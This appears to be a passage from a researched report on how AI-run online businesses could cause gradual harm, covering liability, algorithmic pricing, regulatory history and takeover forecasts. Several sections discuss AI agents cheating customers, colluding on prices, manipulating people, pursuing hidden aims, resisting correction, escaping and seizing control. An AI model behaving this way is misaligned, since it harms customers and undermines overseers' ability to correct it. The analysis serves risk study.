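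In this example, peace is worth more than a surprise attack only if the gain from trade exceeds 2. If AI systems learn to make almost everything themselves and the gain falls to 1, peace is worth 4 and a surprise attack is worth 5. Salib and Goldstein expect comparative advantage to keep such trade worthwhile for longer than many assume, but they don't claim it always will.

When the paper was presented online, a reader asked whether capable systems with property rights would soon own everything. One co-author accepted that AI systems might come to hold almost all property, but thought people could still be very rich by today's standards. This is arithmetically possible, since 1% of an economy 1,000 times larger would be ten times today's entire economy. But people could be much richer and still have almost no influence, like Christiano's low savers.

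The reader suggested giving rights only to the first such systems and limiting how much they could own. To enforce that limit, officials would need to know which companies belong to which system, but an agent that can copy itself could spread its property across thousands of companies.

The proposal addresses violent conflict. The harm in the business scenarios happens during peaceful trade, so it would continue even if the proposal succeeded completely.

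### Who pays when an agent cheats someone

Today an AI agent can't be a defendant, so a victim has to find a person or company to sue. Courts have shown little sympathy for owners who blame their software. In February 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

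A customer who sues for fraud usually has to show that the seller knew the claim was false or didn't care whether it was true, whereas the FTC can act against a deceptive advertisement without proving intent. An owner who told the agent to invent a doctor's approval is clearly liable for fraud. An owner who left the agent alone for a month and never read the listings has a better defence, though a judge might well call that reckless.

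Buczek (2026), in *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility*, reports on a plan to stop people from escaping criminal responsibility by using AI. A Missouri bill would make the "owner or user" responsible for any harm. That wording doesn't specify how to divide the blame between a shop's owner and the company that rents the shop its agent. The state's chamber of commerce warned that the bill's unclear definitions could lead to lawsuits.

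Delaware's AIC would protect its member from the company's debts unless the member underfunded it or used it to commit fraud or break the law. Suppose an AIC has $10,000 and its agent, unprompted, cheats 1,000 customers of $40 each. The customers have lost $40,000, so even if the AIC still has the full $10,000, each gets back only $10. In an ordinary LLC, they could also sue the human manager who lied to them, but an AIC has no such manager.

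The plan's supporters replied in Fortune (2026) that a legal identity gives victims "a defined target to which responsibility and damages can attach". CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026) makes a similar case for a company that people own and AI systems run. It argues that when many copies of an agent split up and merge, a victim may be unable to tell which one did the damage, but can still sue a registered company with assets. Both arguments work only if the company has enough money or insurance to pay.

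### Prices set by software

Lawmakers have moved faster on pricing, where one problem is that software can help rival sellers keep prices high. Since January 2026, California has prohibited sellers from using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and from pressuring others to adopt the prices it recommends. Two shops that rent the same AI model might count as sharing an algorithm. But if their agents each learn to avoid a price war, as the GPT-4 agents did in Fish and colleagues' experiment, there may be no agreement for a court to find.

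Software can also charge each customer a different price. *Beware of the billion-dollar business with zero employees* (Davis, 2026) describes a test in which 40 volunteers ordered the same groceries from the same shops at the same time through Instacart and received different prices. Instacart described the practice as short-term, randomised price testing. Davis expects AI agents to use such methods to find the most that each person will pay.

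Since November 2025, New York has required many sellers to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. The law doesn't ban the practice, and it wouldn't require a notice for a test that assigned prices at random. A parent who sees the notice beside a $9 planner can at least check whether the same planner sells for $6 elsewhere.

### Why the switch might stay on

Even people who can stop a harmful business may have reasons not to. The owner who holds the password also receives the profit. Governments collect money too. Delaware gets about a quarter of its annual state budget from incorporation fees, according to Davis. Most customers of Delaware's companies live elsewhere, so changing the rules could lose the state a lot of revenue while protecting few of its own residents. If governments also come to depend less on their citizens' work, as Kulveit and colleagues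 expect, they may have even less reason to intervene.

If only one country acts, the business may move abroad. A shop that sells files can do this more easily than one with a warehouse. But the business still has to collect money from customers in the country it left, and card networks can refuse to deal with it. The seller could accept cryptocurrency instead, though few parents buying a planner are likely to use it.

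Harm spread across many shops also lacks an obvious defendant. Suppose 10,000 shops each cheat 100 customers of $6. The total loss is $6 million, but each shop is responsible for only $600, and no customer will hire a lawyer over $6. If investigating a shop costs $5,000, a regulator would have to spend $50 million to cover them all.

Acting through the few companies that all these shops use makes far more sense. An American law in force since June 2023 requires online marketplaces to verify the identity of sellers who make at least 200 sales and take in at least $5,000 in a year. The law covers physical goods, so it probably doesn't apply to a downloadable planner, and an operator could stay under the thresholds by splitting its trade among several small accounts. Legislators could fix both problems by extending the law to digital goods and lowering the thresholds, though this would be some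 burden on honest people who sell a few things from home.

### Two slow harms that governments stopped

Governments have corrected gradual harm before, even when it had no single victim or culprit. In 1974, two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in many spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer that protects people from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. After scientists found severe ozone loss over Antarctica, countries agreed on the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and rich countries had stopped nearly all CFC production by 1996. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that refused to join, which reduced the advantage of staying out. Even so, the ozone over Antarctica may not recover until about 2066.

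American patent medicines took longer to regulate. Thousands of sellers made false medical claims in the nineteenth century, but Congress didn't pass a national law against mislabelled drugs until 1906. In 1911, the Supreme Court decided that the law covered false statements about a medicine's ingredients but not a false claim that it cured cancer. Congress extended the law to false claims of cures in 1912, but prosecutors had to prove that the seller meant to deceive, and sellers could say they believed in their remedies. Congress removed this requirement only in 1938, a year after a poisonous medicine killed about 100 people.

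The owner who never reads the agent's listings could use much the same defence as those sellers. Like patent medicines, AI-run shops are also numerous, and a seller can easily change a label. But most of these shops currently depend on a few large suppliers of AI models and payment services, and governments found the small number of CFC producers much easier to deal with. That advantage would shrink if good open models let anyone run a shop without an account that a model provider could close.

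## Arguments and forecasts about how severe and how fast the change would be

An existential catastrophe would be permanent, unlike the harm from patent medicines, which lasted decades, or the damage to the ozone layer over Antarctica, which is still recovering. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) uses the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. This would include extinction, a collapse of civilisation with no recovery, or a dictatorship that nobody could ever remove.

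A harm can be enormous and still not meet this standard. If fake shops and junk messages made everyone stop buying from strangers online, the damage would be huge, but people could rebuild trust later with better identity checks. Bales also allows that the standard could be met while most people live tolerable lives, if AI systems permanently make the important decisions and humanity never gets the much better future it could have had. Someone who cares mainly about living standards might not call that a catastrophe. So people can agree on all the facts about a gradual loss of influence and still disagree about whether it meets the severity condition.

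### Small harms and a trigger

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) describes an accumulative hypothesis, in which many smaller harms from AI weaken society over the years, until an event that a healthier society would have survived causes a collapse with no recovery. She compares this to climate change, where individually minor emissions add up to a major effect. She contrasts the accumulative hypothesis with what she calls the decisive hypothesis, Ord's view of an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event.

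The mechanism comes from systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another. A disturbance in one part spreads to others through their connections. Sometimes it grows along the way, as when one power station fails and the extra load knocks out others. The whole system changes abruptly past some threshold.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Fake videos and targeted propaganda have made public debate almost impossible, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, mutual distrust prevents a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

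Online businesses could contribute to the distrust and the lost wages in this story, but not to the attack on the grids. The story also ends suddenly, whereas Kulveit and colleagues describe a slow loss of influence that needs no trigger.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, citing COVID-19, which began in one region and disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption spreads quickly, but most of the affected economies and supply chains recovered, so it is weak evidence that the damage would be permanent.

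Her paper shows that an accumulative catastrophe is a coherent possibility. She leaves open where the critical thresholds lie, how different feedback loops would combine, and what the warning signs would be. She suggests that computer simulations could help answer these questions.

A simple model shows how much depends on these missing numbers. Let *h* be the damage that AI-run businesses add each year and *r* the share of existing damage that society repairs each year. After *t* years, the total is

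$$D_t = \frac{h}{r}\left[1-(1-r)^t\right]$$

which levels off at *h*/*r*. Suppose businesses add 10 units of damage a year, society repairs 25% of the total each year, and collapse becomes possible at 100 units. The damage then levels off at 40 and never comes near the threshold. If the repair rate is only 5%, the damage heads towards 200 and passes 100 after 14 years. If repair stays at 25% but the damage added each year keeps doubling, the total passes 100 in the fourth year. A steady stream of harm can therefore continue indefinitely without causing a collapse, provided that society keeps repairing the damage at a reasonable rate.

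### Harms that weaken the response

Bales explains how the repair rate might fall, using a model of a polycrisis, a set of crises that make one another worse. In the model, AI causes several separate harms, such as disinformation, lower wages and cyberattacks. These harms interact, so together they do much more damage than the sum of what each would have done alone, enough to cause or amount to an existential catastrophe.

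The harms interact mainly by reducing society's ability to deal with problems, and Bales describes four ways this happens. Inequality can cause unrest, because more people compete for a few elite positions and those who fail turn against the system. Responding to one harm uses up money and staff that another needs, as the response to COVID-19 did in British hospitals. Rich people can protect themselves with private hospitals and gated communities, so those with the most power have the least reason to act. Disinformation makes it harder for people to agree on what the problem is.

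The second mechanism applies most directly to online businesses. A consumer regulator with 100 investigators might cope with dishonest shops in a normal year. If 60 of them have to work on AI-assisted bank fraud instead, the shops stay open longer, even though they haven't changed. In the model above, this lowers *r* but doesn't change *h*.

Bales claims only that such a catastrophe is plausible enough to investigate, and compares the investigation to NASA studying how a mission could fail. The paper deliberately focuses on how things could go wrong, but Bales notes that AI might help cyber defenders more than attackers, that a dramatic accident might lead to careful regulation, and that AI could make governments more capable. Any of these would raise the repair rate. The main open question is whether the interactions make matters worse on balance, and the paper can't answer it because it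 sets aside most of the favourable ones.

The model also includes harms unrelated to shops, such as biological weapons, and the case for a catastrophe is weaker without them. Ordinary commerce could still take people partway along one of Bales's routes to catastrophe, in which competition pushes organisations to hand more and more decisions to AI. Critch's Production Web describes a similar process.

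### Settling for a small share

Katja Grace's *Partial value takeover without world takeover* (2024) considers AI systems that have unusual aims of their own, rather than ones that only serve their owners. Grace argues that such a system would often do better to promote its aims openly and get a little of what it wants than to hide them until it was strong enough to take over the world, which is the usual fear.

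Grace's deliberately silly example is a system that wants red vertical stripes near the letter X. It could design a logo, or invent a slang word and use it with the huge number of people who talk to it. She suggests that controlling 1% of the world might bring about 1% of the future, on average. If so, gambling on a takeover is better only when the chance of success is above 1%, and most systems weaker than a superintelligence would presumably have a lower chance.

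One commenter pointed out that people "take over" small fractions of the world all the time by earning money and owning property. Running a business would be an obvious way for an AI system to do the same. For example, the agent that sells planners could print the stripes on every allergy chart and spend its surplus on advertising them.

If Grace is right, we should see more AI systems openly pursuing odd aims and fewer hiding them. But human values could then shift a great deal before any AI system could take over. At worst, people might lose nearly everything they care about this way, although Grace is unsure and notes that some of the changes could be harmless.

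Another commenter replied that developers would train away visible misbehaviour. They would correct systems that showed their aims early, so the remaining misaligned systems would have either almost no power or enough to resist correction. But the commenter added that training against obvious persuasion might produce subtler persuasion, which would leave some systems with moderate influence.

The reply depends on somebody noticing the behaviour and wanting to stop it. If an agent manipulates customers and profits rise, its owner has a reason not to stop it, and a developer can't retrain copies of an open model that others have already downloaded. Training hasn't steadily improved behaviour either, as the return of price-fixing in Claude Fable 5 showed. The reply is therefore convincing for aims that lose the owner money, but much less so for profitable ones.

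Commenters also disagreed about whether a system that grew rich through trade would eventually turn to force. One argued that if AI systems already owned 99.999% of all wealth, fighting for the rest might cost more than it was worth. Others answered that the land and raw materials people depend on would be worth far more to the AI systems than people's legal property, and that leaving people any independent resources would be a risk. Another commenter argued that conquest was more profitable than investment for most of history, until industry made wars so destructive that the winner gained little. Systems that could rebuild quickly and copy their best workers, in this commenter's view, might make conquest profitable again.

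This matters a lot for whether people survive, but less for whether they keep any influence, because people with 0.001% of the world's wealth would already have lost almost all their economic power, whether or not anyone attacked them.

### If AI improves very fast

Bales assumes that change will be slow enough for people to follow. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (AI Futures Project, 2025) rejects that assumption. The group, which publishes forecasts of AI progress, expected AI systems to begin improving themselves in a self-reinforcing loop within two to ten years, or between about 2027 and 2035. It expected the resulting systems to be so capable that present arguments about what AI can't do would no longer matter. In the example with the low repair rate, commercial harm took 14 years to reach the threshold, so on this forecast the self-improvement loop would begin first.

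A commenter on Grace's post made the objection more specific, arguing that an AI system able to support itself, by crime for instance, would probably also be able to speed up AI research dramatically. A leading laboratory would therefore have used similar systems to build far stronger ones before an escaped system could change the world's values much.

The trials with real money support this objection. None of Bottleneck Labs' agents found a paying customer, while agents at OpenAI already complete many short research tasks. Research has advantages over selling because experiments often give clear results and researchers already want the help. AI may therefore transform AI research before it can reliably run a shop.

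How much this reduces the danger from slow harm depends on how likely the faster change is. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year of a sudden change that overtakes everything else. A process that needs 14 years then has a chance of

$$0.9^{14} \approx 0.23$$

of finishing first, even if no regulator ever interferes. If the yearly chance is 2%, this rises to about 75%. People who agree completely about online businesses can therefore reach very different conclusions about severity because they disagree about AI research.

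Slow commercial harm might make a later, sudden catastrophe more likely, even if it never became one itself. Bales argues that an AI takeover is more plausible in a society already in a polycrisis, because people would be slower to recognise the danger and agree on a response, and AI systems might already control much of the economy.

### If businesses adopt AI slowly

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue the opposite in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, much as electricity did. A new AI method has no economic effect until someone builds a useful product from it and organisations change how they work, and each step takes time.

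Their main historical example is the electric generator, which had little effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station. Factory owners gained little from electricity until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and reorganised their staff. AI use also looks more limited when measured by time. About 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours.

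Slow adoption gives institutions time to respond. Narayanan and Kapoor mention the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices in which automated trading probably played a part. The crash led to new limits on trading, including automatic pauses. In the earlier model, damage that grows slowly is easier to repair as it appears.

AI Futures Project replies that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious users, but the most aggressive ones set the pace. The group cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT in making clinical decisions, even though hospitals may take years to approve a prediction tool. Another study found that AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in one year. The group also doubts that hours of use are a good measure, since most people spend only a few minutes a week on Amazon.

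The surveys show that people adopt AI quickly when they can do so without asking their employer, but not that they hand over decisions equally quickly. A doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan still chooses the treatment. Humans lose influence only if the chatbot or its owner chooses instead.

Online shops differ from Edison's factories because a person can start an AI-run shop without reorganising anything. Kapoor and Narayanan made a similar distinction in the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology* in May 2026. Their prediction that AI will affect jobs slowly depends on organisations adopting it slowly, but someone who wants to misuse AI doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt it. The harm from misuse then depends on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders. The same reasoning applies to a spammer or a dishonest seller.

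Their argument is therefore a good reply to scenarios in which most people soon lose their wages, but a weak one to the volume version of the claim, since a million new shops can open in a month and all send unwanted messages. The argument still applies to customers, who also change their habits slowly, so the shops can't all find buyers in that time.

Governments also may not use the time they have to respond. Even the treaty on CFCs came 13 years after the first warning. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to invest in resilience, meaning defences spread across society, but concede that governments have been reluctant. Narayanan, in slides titled *AI as Normal Technology*, is more optimistic about preparations for catastrophic risks: "We have work to do but we're on track."

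Economic statistics don't yet show whether the fast or the slow view is right. Kapoor and Narayanan cite the writer Derek Thompson's observation that American growth was average and unemployment below 5% in spring 2026. This fits their prediction of slow change, but it would also fit a forecast in which AI laboratories change first and the rest of the economy changes a few years later.

### What the forecasts measure

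The available forecasts are mostly about what AI will be able to do, and none of those below covers whether AI-run businesses will gradually cause lasting harm.

| Source | What it predicts | When | Bearing on slow commercial harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, 2025 | AI enters a loop of self-improvement | Within 2–10 years | Limits the time available |
| Metaculus forecasters, as the 2025 essay reports | "Human-machine intelligence parity" | 95% chance by 2040 | Very little |
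| Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025 | AI transforms the economy | Over decades | Allows time for both harm and correction |

The Metaculus question is less relevant than it sounds, because forecasters were predicting performance on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor criticise it for this reason, since passing an exam is weak evidence that a system can do a job. Their own prediction concerns the right subject, but they call it a median outcome and give no probabilities, so a reader can't tell how surprised they would be by a transformation in ten years.

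A few personal estimates are closer to the subject. The one in *The Agentic Clusterfuck* includes outcomes short of catastrophe, and Critch's and Davidson's estimates of a gradual loss of control cover far more than online business. We can't combine these estimates into a probability for this threat model.

Forecasters may also be thinking about the wrong harms. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* notes that many people expected AI to manipulate elections, which hadn't happened, while most observers were surprised when flattering chatbots harmed some users' mental health. A forecast limited to false reviews and spam might likewise miss the most important harm from AI-run businesses.

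More useful questions would name a measurable step and a date. Examples are whether, by the end of 2030, shops with no human making day-to-day decisions will account for more than 10% of sales on a large marketplace, and whether refunds and complaints per thousand orders will have doubled by then. For the severity condition, forecasters would need to answer separately for the case where AI research accelerates sharply before 2035 and the case where it doesn't. Otherwise, a low probability of gradual catastrophe could mean either that they expect institutions to cope or that they expect something worse to happen sooner.
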